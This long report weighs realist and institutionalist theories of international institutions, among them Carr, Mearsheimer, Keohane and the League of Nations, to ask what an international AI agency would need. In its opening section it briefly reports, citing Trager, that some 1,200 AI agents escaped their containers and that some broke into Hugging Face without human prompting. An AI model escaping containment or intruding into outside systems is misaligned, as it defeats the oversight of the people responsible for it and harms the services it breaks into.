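# What Makes International Institutions Effective, and What That Means for an International AI Agency

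## International institutions and the three conditions they are said to need

International institutions are sets of rules that states agree on, usually with an organization that has staff and a budget to run them. For example, a passenger can board in Nairobi and land in Oslo under much the same safety rules because governments write the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization into their own law. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed international institutions for artificial intelligence too. In this report, an AI agency is any proposed international body with authority over the development or use of advanced AI.

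An international AI agency would probably have no army or police of its own to make states obey it. Its rules would most constrain the governments with the most advanced AI, which are also best placed to ignore them. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an agency in 2023, he added that only member states could create it, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*. Member states could also cut the agency's budget, keep its inspectors out or leave.

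### Why anyone proposes an AI agency

The case for international AI institutions starts from harms that cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of possible bodies, argues that national regulation may fail to protect even a state's own residents, because people can use a model far from where its developer built it, and an accident or misuse in one country can hurt people in another. In 2023 the examples were models that could reinvent dangerous chemicals or help to write cyberweapons. By 2026 there were actual incidents. The Oxford governance scholar Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, describes how some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their digital containers, and how some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human prompting.

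The concern is especially strong for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and stronger still for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement. Trager suggests states should allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and only where people can stop it.

Competition makes it harder for any one government to act alone. A government that slows its own developers may fear that a rival will take the lead, so each goes faster than it would if the others held back. Trager writes that China and the United States both seem to believe they must outdo each other to dominate militarily and economically, and the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". But the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest is not a race and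 is not worth running. Even if they are right, an agency would have to deal with governments that think they are in a race.

Frontier AI development is also concentrated in very few places, which makes control look feasible. It depends on compute, the processing power that specialized chips supply for training and running models. US companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, according to Foreign Affairs. An agency supported by both governments could therefore monitor most of what it needed to. This concentration may not last. The 2023 survey cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, and cheaper training would let many more states and companies develop dangerous capabilities.

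The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and sends inspectors to verify that states use it peacefully. Its staff work inside the plants that handle nuclear material. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that this gives countries without nuclear programmes an assurance they could not provide for themselves. For this reason, the IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency.

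Accascina adds that no international body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work in this way. OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023. By March 2024, many experts expected several overlapping institutions instead of one, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The nuclear comparison has persisted, though, and a candidate to lead the UN made it in September 2026, according to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

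### Sovereignty, anarchy and two views of institutions

Sovereignty is a state's claim to final authority within its territory. Britain, for example, decides that its cars drive on the left, and France has no say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* compares the recognition that states give one another to a no-trespassing law. States can still hand over part of their authority, as many members of the European Union have done with currency and trade while keeping control of defence.

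An episode from June 2026 illustrates what sovereignty means for AI. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later it allowed a release to roughly a hundred American institutions. Accascina reports that European officials complained in public, but the decision belonged to the White House. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that private companies, more than states, now control access to frontier models and the compute behind them. That is true of daily business, but the June episode suggests that the government can overrule them when it chooses to.

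In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above sovereign states. It does not mean disorder. A tenant whose landlord keeps the deposit can go to court, and the court can send bailiffs, but a government whose treaty partner cheats has no higher authority that can force the partner to comply.

Realism is the view that power and the fear of rivals drive what states do, and that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. Since no common authority makes and enforces rules, each state has to look after its own survival, however friendly other states seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* calls this self-help.

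Liberal internationalism is the view that rules, organizations, trade and law can make states cooperate and keep peace. An example might be a car that workers in Germany assemble from French parts under common European rules. Both countries gain from this arrangement and would lose by ending it.

Many arrangements of this kind already work, in areas from aviation to shipping. The political scientist Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, called their existence at least an apparent anomaly for realism. Realists have to explain why states that don't trust each other keep building institutions.

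### The three conditions

Realists such as E. H. Carr and John Mearsheimer do not deny that institutions exist. Their doubt concerns when institutions can restrain anyone, and it comes down to three conditions, each of them necessary:

- Support: the states with most power over the matter accept the rules and put resources behind them.
- Acquiescence: other states able to obstruct go along, willingly or because staying out is worse.
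- Coercive backing: someone can and will impose costs on a violator, by force, sanctions or exclusion from a market.

"Power over the matter" differs from power in general. The Netherlands has a modest army, but it makes some of the most advanced machines for printing chips, so it could do a good deal to help or spoil an agreement on AI. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply other parts of the same chain. For frontier AI, then, support chiefly concerns the United States and China, while acquiescence concerns a longer list of countries that an ordinary ranking of military powers would miss.

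The argument can also become circular. Inferring great-power support from an institution's success would make the theory impossible to disprove. The evidence for each condition has to be separate from the outcome and, where possible, predate it.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Leading states join, pay, and change their own laws or programmes at some cost to themselves | They stay out, exempt themselves, withhold money, or leave once the rules begin to hurt |
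| Acquiescence | States able to obstruct join, or stay out without helping violators | They set up a rival body, supply violators, or host the activity that the rules forbid |
| Coercive backing | Someone has the means to punish and a record of using them; known violators lose more than they gained | Known breaches bring protests and nothing else, or those able to punish cannot agree to act |

A government's signature on a treaty is weak evidence of support, and what the government would have wanted without the treaty matters more. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* illustrates this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came only once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. Budgets are a better sign of support than speeches, and on AI they suggest that support is uneven. A Chatham House paper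 finds that states disagree radically about how important AI will be, and so differ in the money and concessions they will offer.

Coercive backing is the hardest condition to observe. If no state has been punished, the threat of punishment may be credible enough to prevent cheating, or states may be cheating without consequence. Widely known breaches are more informative because they show whether anyone punishes the violator.

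Critics also attack coercive backing more than the other conditions. Brewster (2013) notes that scholars in two fields have separately stressed how reputation sustains cooperation without central enforcement: a state that breaks its word finds it harder to make the next bargain. The "managerial" school, whose best-known members are Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, goes further, arguing that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. It attributes most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or economic shocks, and proposes consultation, technical help and openness as the remedy. Loss of reputation is not coercive backing as defined above, so an institution that held a powerful state to burdensome rules through reputation or consultation alone would be evidence against the realists.

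### Force, sanctions and markets

Coercion itself comes in several forms, which differ in who has to act and at what cost.

Military force is the plainest form of coercion, but it can do enormous damage and still leave inspectors with much the same question as before. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA neither ordered nor carried out the strikes, though its director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in the preceding days that he could not be sure Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reports that Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. In 2026 Grossi believed that almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still at an underground site in Isfahan.

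Government sanctions are penalties short of force, such as banning trade with a state, freezing its assets or withholding a technology. Their strength depends on whether the target can find a substitute. US controls on advanced chips were meant to slow China's progress in AI, not to punish it for breaking an agreement, but they also withhold a technology. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that within a year of one tightening of the controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for Huawei phones of a kind the controls were meant to block.

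Exclusion from a market works differently, by making access depend on meeting a standard. Those who fall short lose customers or suppliers, often through the decisions of private firms. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a blacklist of countries that don't meet its standards. Trager explains that banks often stop dealing with those countries because mishandling a risky client can lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars. He proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

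If exclusion from a market is enough, an AI agency could work without laboratory inspectors or threats of war. A realist would answer that banks fear those fines because governments impose them, and that access to dollars depends heavily on the US government. Market exclusion may then be an indirect form of great-power coercion, which would work well against small states but poorly against whichever state controls the market.

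### What it means for an institution to be effective

People call an institution effective in at least three senses. They may mean that it functions, in that it meets, pays its staff and publishes reports. They may mean that states comply with its rules. Or they may mean that states behave differently than they would have without it.

Compliance is a poor guide to changed behaviour. If a treaty caps emissions above what every member already emits, all of them comply without changing anything. A member could even pollute more than before and still comply, a possibility that Putnam, in *Resurrecting Compliance*, notes for treaties in general. If a treaty instead demands a 50 per cent cut, and members that would otherwise have cut nothing manage 30 per cent, they are all in breach even though the treaty has greatly reduced emissions. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, draws a related distinction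 between cooperation and harmony, in which each state, pursuing its own interest, happens to do what suits the others anyway.

The sharpest reply to the managerial school rests on this distinction. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to sign treaties that they expect to keep.

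Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the heavier the punishment has to be. Suppose that the other party answers cheating by suspending the agreement for *n* periods. The treaty holds if

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is the cheater's loss in each period of punishment, and δ is the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. With δ at 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, two periods of punishment count for about 1.85 times L. Permanent punishment counts for 19 times L, and nothing can count for more. In their worked example two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of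 punishment behind it. The deepest treaty that even permanent punishment can hold together cuts them by 37.19 per cent. The example is hypothetical, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

"Effective" has to mean "changes behaviour" if we are to judge the realists, since nobody disputes that institutions exist or that states keep many of their promises. This is also the hardest sense to measure, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the institution. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing as the estimate, or projecting the earlier trend, and admit that both methods are crude. Both would be even cruder for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

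How much coercion an AI agency needs will depend on what it requires of states. The 2023 survey includes a commission of experts to assess risks and a joint project for safety research. These require little that states would refuse, so they could probably run with hardly any enforcement. An agency with the power to stop a government's developers from training their next model would require a very deep commitment. A further difficulty in that case is that the formula assumes other states will still be able to punish the cheater afterwards. If recursive self-improvement gave the first state to achieve it a lasting lead, that state might have little to fear from punishment, and L would be close to zero when G was largest.

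## Why realists say institutions follow power, and how institutionalists answer

The three conditions grew out of an argument over why the peace of 1919 failed. E. H. Carr, a historian who had worked for the British Foreign Office, made the realist case in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He thought the founders of the League of Nations, created after the First World War to prevent another, had paid too little attention to power.

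### Carr and the harmony of interests

Carr traced the mistake to nineteenth-century economics. Admirers of Adam Smith held that people who pursue their own interests also serve the community, and that free trade extends the benefit to all nations. After 1918 many people reasoned the same way about peace. They thought that because war ruins everyone, every nation has an interest in peace, and any government that threatens it must be foolish or wicked. Carr called this the doctrine of the harmony of interests. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* lists it among the fallacies he attacked, along with the belief that public opinion would support action against aggressors.

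Nations may all prefer peace to war and still disagree about which peace. *The Twenty Years' Crisis Precis*, Domsalla's student summary of Carr's book, quotes his point that some nations wanted to keep the status quo without fighting for it, while others wanted to change it without fighting. If two sisters inherit a house in which one of them already lives, both would hate a lawsuit, but the sister in the house can praise family harmony without giving anything up. Britain, with its empire, was in much the same position in the 1930s, while Germany had lost land and most of its army under the Treaty of Versailles. Carr thought that privileged groups usually believe in the doctrine sincerely, and he didn't accuse the British of lying.

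He had similar doubts about law. In *The Foundations of Law* (Carr, reissued 2016), a chapter of the book, he warns against accepting too quickly the popular hope that governments could take their disputes to an impartial court, away from politics. At home, a parliament can repeal an unjust law and the police can enforce a court's judgment. International law had no parliament, no police and no court that states were obliged to attend, so it mostly preserved the last settlement. The winners of the last war had usually written that settlement, so they had good reason to call treaties sacred, and respect for treaties was partly a policy of the states that were satisfied with the existing order.

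Without a parliament to revise the settlement, dissatisfied states could either put up with it or threaten to fight. Carr thought finding methods of peaceful change was the fundamental problem of international politics. *Peaceful Change* (Carr, reissued 2016) opens with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. Carr's model was bargaining between employers and workers. Employers made concessions because workers could strike, and over time both sides came to prefer negotiation. Carr's international examples included the Anglo-Irish treaty of 1921.

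Another of Carr's examples was the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. In the first edition he described it as the nearest approach to peaceful change in recent years, but Germany occupied Prague less than six months after the agreement. *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis* (Wilson, 2009) discusses his support for appeasement and his failed forecasts. Concessions keep the peace only if the dissatisfied state wants something limited, and Carr had no reliable way to tell whether it did.

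Carr was only partly a realist. He thought that consistent realism leaves people without a goal, a basis for moral judgment or a reason to act. He also expected an international order to last only if other states found its leaders tolerant, or at least preferable to any practicable alternative, and he wanted those who benefit most from an order to make concessions to those who benefit least. Of the three conditions, he had most to say about acquiescence, which he thought satisfied powers would have to earn through such concessions.

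Carr's opponents were probably less naive than he made them look. Wilson (1998), in *The Myth of the First Great Debate*, argues that no self-conscious "utopian" school ever existed and that the label was a clever device for discrediting things Carr disliked. According to Rood (2025), Carr misread Alfred Zimmern, one of his targets, and their views were closer than he allowed. So the League's failure can't simply count as a defeat for people who had never thought about power.

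### Mearsheimer's argument, step by step

The Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer has defended Carr's view that states compete for power at one another's expense, most directly in a memorial lecture, *E.H. Carr vs. Idealism* (2005). His fullest argument about institutions is older. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
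2. Every state has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may be friendly now and change later.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, although poor information leads them into mistakes.

Together, these give even a peaceful state reasons to be afraid, though none of them implies that states are aggressive. A state can't be sure that its neighbour is harmless, so it tries to become stronger than its possible enemies, which makes them less safe. Mearsheimer cites German reunification, which immediately worried Britain and France, although both had been close allies of West Germany for almost 45 years.

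States in this position can still cooperate, but two worries limit how much. One is that the other side will cheat. This is especially dangerous in military matters, where a state that cheats might gain enough of an advantage to win a war. The other is relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its partner. If a trade agreement made one country $10 billion richer and its rival $20 billion richer, the first country might still refuse it, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons.

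Mearsheimer uses relative gains to extend his argument from armies to economics. If wealth can buy military power, states have security reasons to care how they divide the profits of trade. He cites research by Stephen Krasner on international communications, by Joseph Grieco on trade barriers and by Michael Mastanduno on American policy towards Japanese fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. In all three studies, governments worried about who would gain more, but very little about cheating. But these were mostly dealings among allies, and Mearsheimer agrees with a critic that fear for survival can't easily explain them. Governments may instead have wanted their own companies to win.

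He accepts that states cooperate when a deal roughly matches the distribution of power. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, joined forces against Poland in 1939, and the Cold War superpowers signed several arms control agreements. In his view, the strongest states create institutions and shape them to keep or increase their power. He writes that NATO helped to prevent a third world war but was essentially an American tool, and that peace depended mainly on the balance of power behind it.

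His objections to collective security are more specific. Under it, states promise to treat an attack on any member as an attack on all and to respond together with overwhelming force. This requires them to trust one another, but the system exists because some state may attack, and nobody can know in advance which one. Every member therefore still has reason to prepare for its own defence. A member that disarmed and relied on the others could be destroyed if they failed to help.

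Mearsheimer counts nine requirements that such a system would have to meet. Members must be able to tell the aggressor from the victim, which historians still cannot do for the First World War. They must regard all aggression as wrong, though many people were glad when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and removed Pol Pot. They must be willing to fight their friends (he could not imagine the United States attacking Britain or Israel) and to work alongside old enemies. They must share the burden fairly, though each would prefer that others carry it. They must respond quickly, but the United States needed more than six months to assemble a coalition to free Kuwait. They must turn local wars into international ones and give up their freedom to decide whether to fight. Finally, people who join because they find war horrible must still be ready to fight.

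Several of these difficulties are specific to war. An institution that punished violators by withholding technology would not have to ask anyone to die for a distant country. Its members would still have trouble punishing their friends and sharing the burden of enforcement.

Mearsheimer concludes that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. He says anyone who disagrees must show that an institution led states to cooperate when fear of cheating would otherwise have prevented it. That test is fair, but it is as hard to apply as the similar definition of effectiveness as changed behaviour.

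### What Keohane and Martin say institutions supply

Institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states cooperate more when institutions give them information and have them deal with each other repeatedly. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) agree with realists that no higher authority enforces agreements, that states cooperate only when they share some interest, and that collective security in its pure form is unworkable. But they do not think it follows that institutions hardly matter.

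Institutionalists mainly argue that if uncertainty makes a state assume the worst about its rival, reliable information should let it assume something less alarming and spend less on guarding against that rival. Realists value spies for this reason, so they should also value an institution that does similar work in the open. One example is verification, which means using inspections or other evidence to check whether a state keeps an agreement. The argument is limited because Mearsheimer's third assumption is about intentions, and inspectors who count a government's missiles can't know what it will want to do with them in ten years.

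Keohane and Martin also argue that institutions solve problems other than cheating. Two countries may both want a common railway gauge while each prefers its own. Once they choose, neither has any reason to cheat, but they may never agree on the choice. An institution can make one solution stand out, or show over time that the gains are evenly divided. The strongest state may also settle the matter by announcing which gauge it will use. Krasner's work on communications points to that possibility, which is closer to what a realist would expect.

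The two authors think the importance of relative gains varies. Relative gains matter less when there are many states, because a country that falls slightly behind one rival can find allies among the others. They also matter less when weapons favour the defender. Mearsheimer had already argued that such conditions are rare, because there have usually been five or six great powers of unequal strength. Duncan Snidal, whose mathematical work institutionalists rely on here, concedes that relative gains have important consequences when only two states are involved. Frontier AI is currently closer to the two-state case than most subjects of international agreement, because American and Chinese companies control most of the world's compute.

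In perhaps the best-known part of their reply, Keohane and Martin ask why strategic states would invest in institutions that had no effect. In 1995, governments were putting resources and reputation into NATO, the European Union and the new World Trade Organization. Mearsheimer had suggested that American leaders disliked realism and found institutionalist ideas more appealing. Keohane and Martin point out that this would be a strange collective delusion, especially in a theory that assumes states think strategically.

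A better realist answer than delusion is that powerful states pay for institutions because institutions serve their power. But a realist who says this can no longer claim that institutions have no effect, since they must help states achieve their aims, even if they don't set those aims. Spending can't show that an institution restrains the state that pays for it. American spending on NATO was good evidence that NATO was useful to the United States, but it was not evidence either way about whether NATO could have stopped the United States from doing something it badly wanted to do.

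Realism can also be tested by its forecasts. In 1990 Mearsheimer predicted that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably grow weaker. In 1995 Keohane and Martin noted that both were taking in members. NATO had 16 members then and reached 32 when Sweden joined in 2024. Realists can attribute the latest additions to renewed fear of Russia, but that doesn't explain the growth in the 1990s, when Russia was weak.

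The two authors also cite research on particular institutions, though they describe this research as at an early stage. Ronald Mitchell studied rules against oil pollution at sea and found that requiring particular kinds of tanks on ships greatly reduced deliberate discharges, with other explanations controlled for or absent. John Duffield found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces at stable levels that the balance of power could not explain.

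The two sides interpret the Falklands sanctions in opposite ways. After Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community to keep up sanctions, partly by making concessions on the Community's budget. Mearsheimer sees this as an easy bargain that the governments could have struck without the Community. Keohane and Martin reply that outside the Community, only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the Americans waited until fighting had begun. This comparison supports the institutionalist view, but the Community's members were also Britain's neighbours and close trading partners, and might have been more helpful anyway.

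### American leaders and realist advice

In *The False Premise of Realism*, John Ruggie (1995) answers Mearsheimer by describing how American leaders after 1945 repeatedly built institutions against the advice of leading realists. The diplomat George Kennan urged Washington to abandon the plans for the United Nations, and later wanted any American promise to defend Europe to be specific and limited in time. President Truman instead chose a treaty that gave every member of NATO the same protection. The United States also encouraged western Europe to unite, even though a united Europe might become a serious competitor.

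The Suez crisis of 1956 is Ruggie's most detailed case. When Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, President Eisenhower took the matter to the United Nations. Kennan and Hans Morgenthau, the leading academic realist of the day, thought he should have supported his allies. Under American pressure, the attackers agreed to hand over to a new UN force, which grew to about 6,000 soldiers from ten smaller countries. The force supervised the ceasefire and the withdrawal, and then watched the border between Israel and Egypt.

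This is good evidence that a realist adviser can be wrong about what serves a great power, but weaker evidence against the three conditions, because Suez meets all of them. The United States, the most powerful state involved, wanted the UN force, Egypt let it in, and the United States imposed economic sanctions on Britain. If Eisenhower had sided with his allies, the UN would have had no comparable way to make them leave.

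American support for European unity is harder for Mearsheimer to explain, since a state that cares about relative gains should not build up a competitor. Mearsheimer notes that the United States benefited when its allies grew stronger during the Cold War, because they shared an enemy. That explains why the United States was generous, but not why it chose a permanent institution over separate alliances that it could drop more easily. Ruggie believes that looser promises would probably not have outlasted the Cold War. NATO did outlast it, but nobody can directly check whether looser promises would have.

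### Joining because staying out is worse

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that a state can choose to join an institution whose creation has left it worse off. Realists and institutionalists both tend to treat membership as a sign that a state expects to gain. But some states can go ahead without the rest, and this changes the options the rest have. Suppose a country gets a benefit of 5 under existing arrangements. Two larger neighbours then form a trading bloc, and the country's exporters lose customers to firms inside it. The country now gets 2 outside the bloc and would get 3 inside. It applies to join without being threatened, but it is still worse off than before the bloc existed.

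One of Gruber's cases is Mexico, which joined the North American Free Trade Agreement after Canada and the United States had made their own trade agreement. On his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred to keep things as they were before that agreement but joined because this was no longer possible, so they acquiesced without fully consenting.

Gruber's argument counts against a simple version of institutionalism, because wide membership doesn't prove that an institution benefits all its members. It also counts against Mearsheimer's view, because if forming an institution can leave outsiders with worse choices, the institution has changed their behaviour, even though its founders' power made this possible. This way of drawing in outsiders works only if the founders can gain without them. A group of states that limited its own AI development while a strong rival carried on might end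 up worse off, and the rival would then have little reason to join.

### Inspection and punishment in a repeated game

A small mathematical example shows what inspection and punishment each contribute. In the prisoner's dilemma, which institutionalists borrow from game theory, two states each choose whether to keep an agreement or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they meet only once, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat and get 1, when they could have had 3.

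Now suppose that they meet again and again. Each keeps the agreement until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then never cooperates again. Let *d* be the weight that a state gives to the next round, which was δ in the formula of Downs and colleagues. Let *k* be the number of rounds for which cheating goes unnoticed. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

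dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the victim notices after one round, *d* has to be at least 0.5. If it takes four rounds, *d* has to be at least 0.84, so only much more patient states will cooperate.

If other states also impose sanctions that lower the cheat's payoff by another 4 in every punished round, the cheat gets −3 instead of 1, and the right-hand side of the condition falls from 2/4 to 2/8.

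| Lowest *d* at which cooperation holds | Cheating noticed after 1 round | Cheating noticed after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Extra penalty of 4 in each punished round | 0.25 | 0.71 |

With slow detection and no sanctions, the threshold is 0.84. Faster inspection alone lowers it to 0.50, and the penalty alone lowers it to 0.71. The penalty would have to be seven times as large, or 28 per round, to lower the threshold as much as inspection does here. But inspection is useless if the victim learns of the cheating and carries on as before, because the cheat then keeps getting 5 forever. A penalty also can't deter cheating that nobody will ever discover.

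The top row of the table supports the institutionalists, because cooperation holds there without coercive backing. Losing the other side's cooperation is punishment enough. A realist can reply that the game gives both players equal power, whereas a strong state may lose little if a weak one stops cooperating with it.

To add relative gains, suppose each state subtracts some fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. When *w* is 0.5 and cheating is detected after one round, the threshold for *d* rises from 0.50 to 0.78. When *w* is 1, so that a rival's gain hurts as much as one's own gain helps, the threshold reaches 1. Mutual cooperation is then worth no more than mutual cheating, so even perfect inspection can't sustain the agreement. Sanctions still could, since the penalty of 4 would lower the threshold to about 0.56.

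The model also assumes there will be another round. Mearsheimer observes that one betrayal in military affairs may destroy the victim, which leaves nobody to retaliate. Suppose a single round of cheating has a probability *p* of ending the contest, after which the winner gets 5 in every round. With detection after one round and no sanctions, cooperation now requires *d* to be at least 0.5/(1 − *p*). That threshold is 0.67 when *p* is 0.25 and reaches 1 when *p* is 0.5, where no degree of patience is enough. The penalty of 4 helps only until *p* reaches 0.75. An irreversible AI lead would have the same effect as such a victory, so inspection would have to reveal preparations for cheating while other states could still stop them.

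### Whether treaties change what states do

Models can show what might hold an agreement together, but not how often real agreements work. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes expected governments to keep treaties because reconsidering every rule would waste effort, governments negotiate terms that suit them, and they feel bound by their promises. Downs and colleagues objected that if governments write the terms to suit themselves, their compliance may show only that they promised little.

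One answer is that a shallow agreement can become deeper. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts in harmful chemicals. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and they later agreed to phase them out. But the protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, so this case does not show that agreements can deepen without coercion.

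Later researchers tried to measure the problem with statistics. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments usually kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the rule's apparent effect came from selection, because the states that accepted it were already likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect. The exchange shows that estimates of a rule's effect can depend heavily on the method, even when it is fairly easy to check whether states follow the rule.

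The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022), which gathered 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 with the strongest methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results in those fields.

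That finding supports the realists on coercive backing, but other evidence in the article counts against them. Where treaties did work, the effects seemed to come more through socialization and changing norms, which realists say little about, than through slow legal processes. The success of trade agreements is also hard to reconcile with the claim that relative gains spoil economic cooperation.

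There are also reasons for caution. States choose which treaties to join and where to accept enforcement, so a treaty with strong enforcement may work because its members already wanted it to. The 82 studies cover only treaties that researchers chose to examine and could measure, out of more than 250,000 in existence. Averages can hide important exceptions. Shipping is among the fields with disappointing results, but Mitchell found that the rules on tankers' equipment worked. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has the right tanks, and port authorities can detain it if it does not, so these rules also have coercion behind them. Finally, governments may be unwilling to use the enforcement clauses in a treaty.

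### Whether anything could refute the three conditions

Without separate evidence for each condition, realists could blame every failure on a lack of will. Keohane and Martin complain that Mearsheimer's theory lets him explain away contrary evidence in a similar way. He allows that NATO helped to keep the peace, but credits the balance of power. Their own theory lets them do the same. They don't claim that institutions always matter, so when one proves weak, as the International Energy Agency did in the 1979 oil crisis, they can say that this doesn't refute their theory.

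Realists claim that all three conditions are necessary for an institution to be effective, so only an effective institution could refute this claim. The institution must have changed states' behaviour in ways that required some sacrifice from them, and independent evidence must show that at least one condition was missing. An institution that failed even though all three conditions held would show only that they are not sufficient.

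The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a possible counterexample to the realist view. The leading military powers, the United States, Russia and China, all stayed out, but more than 160 states joined, and members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Many of them probably had little need for the mines they gave up. When going without mines became more dangerous, some members reconsidered. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, moved to leave. The treaty shows that an institution can change some states' behaviour without the support of the strongest, but not that it can restrain the strongest, which is harder and is what an AI agency would have to do.

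The European Court of Justice is a more difficult case for realists. It has no police, but research by Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli, cited by Keohane and Martin, describes how it gained far more influence than governments had expected, until European law reached deep into the domestic law of member states. Lawyers and national judges brought much of this about, and a government that wanted to ignore a European ruling could find itself defying its own courts. Coercive backing, as defined, requires force, sanctions or exclusion from a market, and a national judge applying the law is none of these. Realists could widen the definition to include the judge, but that would protect their theory by making it less specific.

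## The League of Nations, 1920–1939

Carr and later realists drew much of their case from the League of Nations, so it is the obvious first test of the three conditions. Maiolo and Robson, in *The League of Nations*, count sixty-two states that were members at some point. The League failed to prevent another world war, but it did settle some disputes. If the realists are right, the conditions should have held in the disputes it settled but not in the others.

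### What the members promised

The League had an Assembly, where every member had one vote, and a smaller Council, where Britain, France, Italy and Japan held permanent seats and other states held temporary ones. Most decisions in either body needed the agreement of every member present, though in some proceedings the votes of the states in dispute did not count.

In Article 10 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack (United Nations, *The Covenant of the League of Nations*). If an attack came, the Council would advise members how to keep this promise. The Covenant still allowed members to go to war, but they first had to take a serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and then wait three months after the ruling. If the Council could not agree on a report,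 members could do whatever they considered necessary for "right and justice".

Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these rules had legally committed an act of war against all the others, and they undertook to cut off all trade and financial dealings with it immediately. The Council could also recommend how many troops, ships and aircraft each member should send. The American lawyer Miller argued in *The Geneva Protocol* that members had no legal or moral duty to send any.

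The duty to cut off trade also soon loosened. Under the resolutions of October 1921, reprinted in Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, each member decided for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant. Members could also start with mild measures and tighten them later.

Governments tried several times to change these promises. In 1923 Canada wanted the Assembly to declare that no member had to fight without its parliament's consent. Persia's single vote blocked the declaration, but all the principal powers voted for it, according to the New Zealand delegate's report (National Library of New Zealand). In 1924 the Assembly adopted a plan to make sanctions compulsory. Fourteen states signed it, but some great powers found the burden too heavy and the plan lapsed, according to the League's handbook (National Library of Scotland). Years before the worst crises, the strongest members were already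 saying they did not want to be bound to enforce the Covenant.

### Which powers were missing

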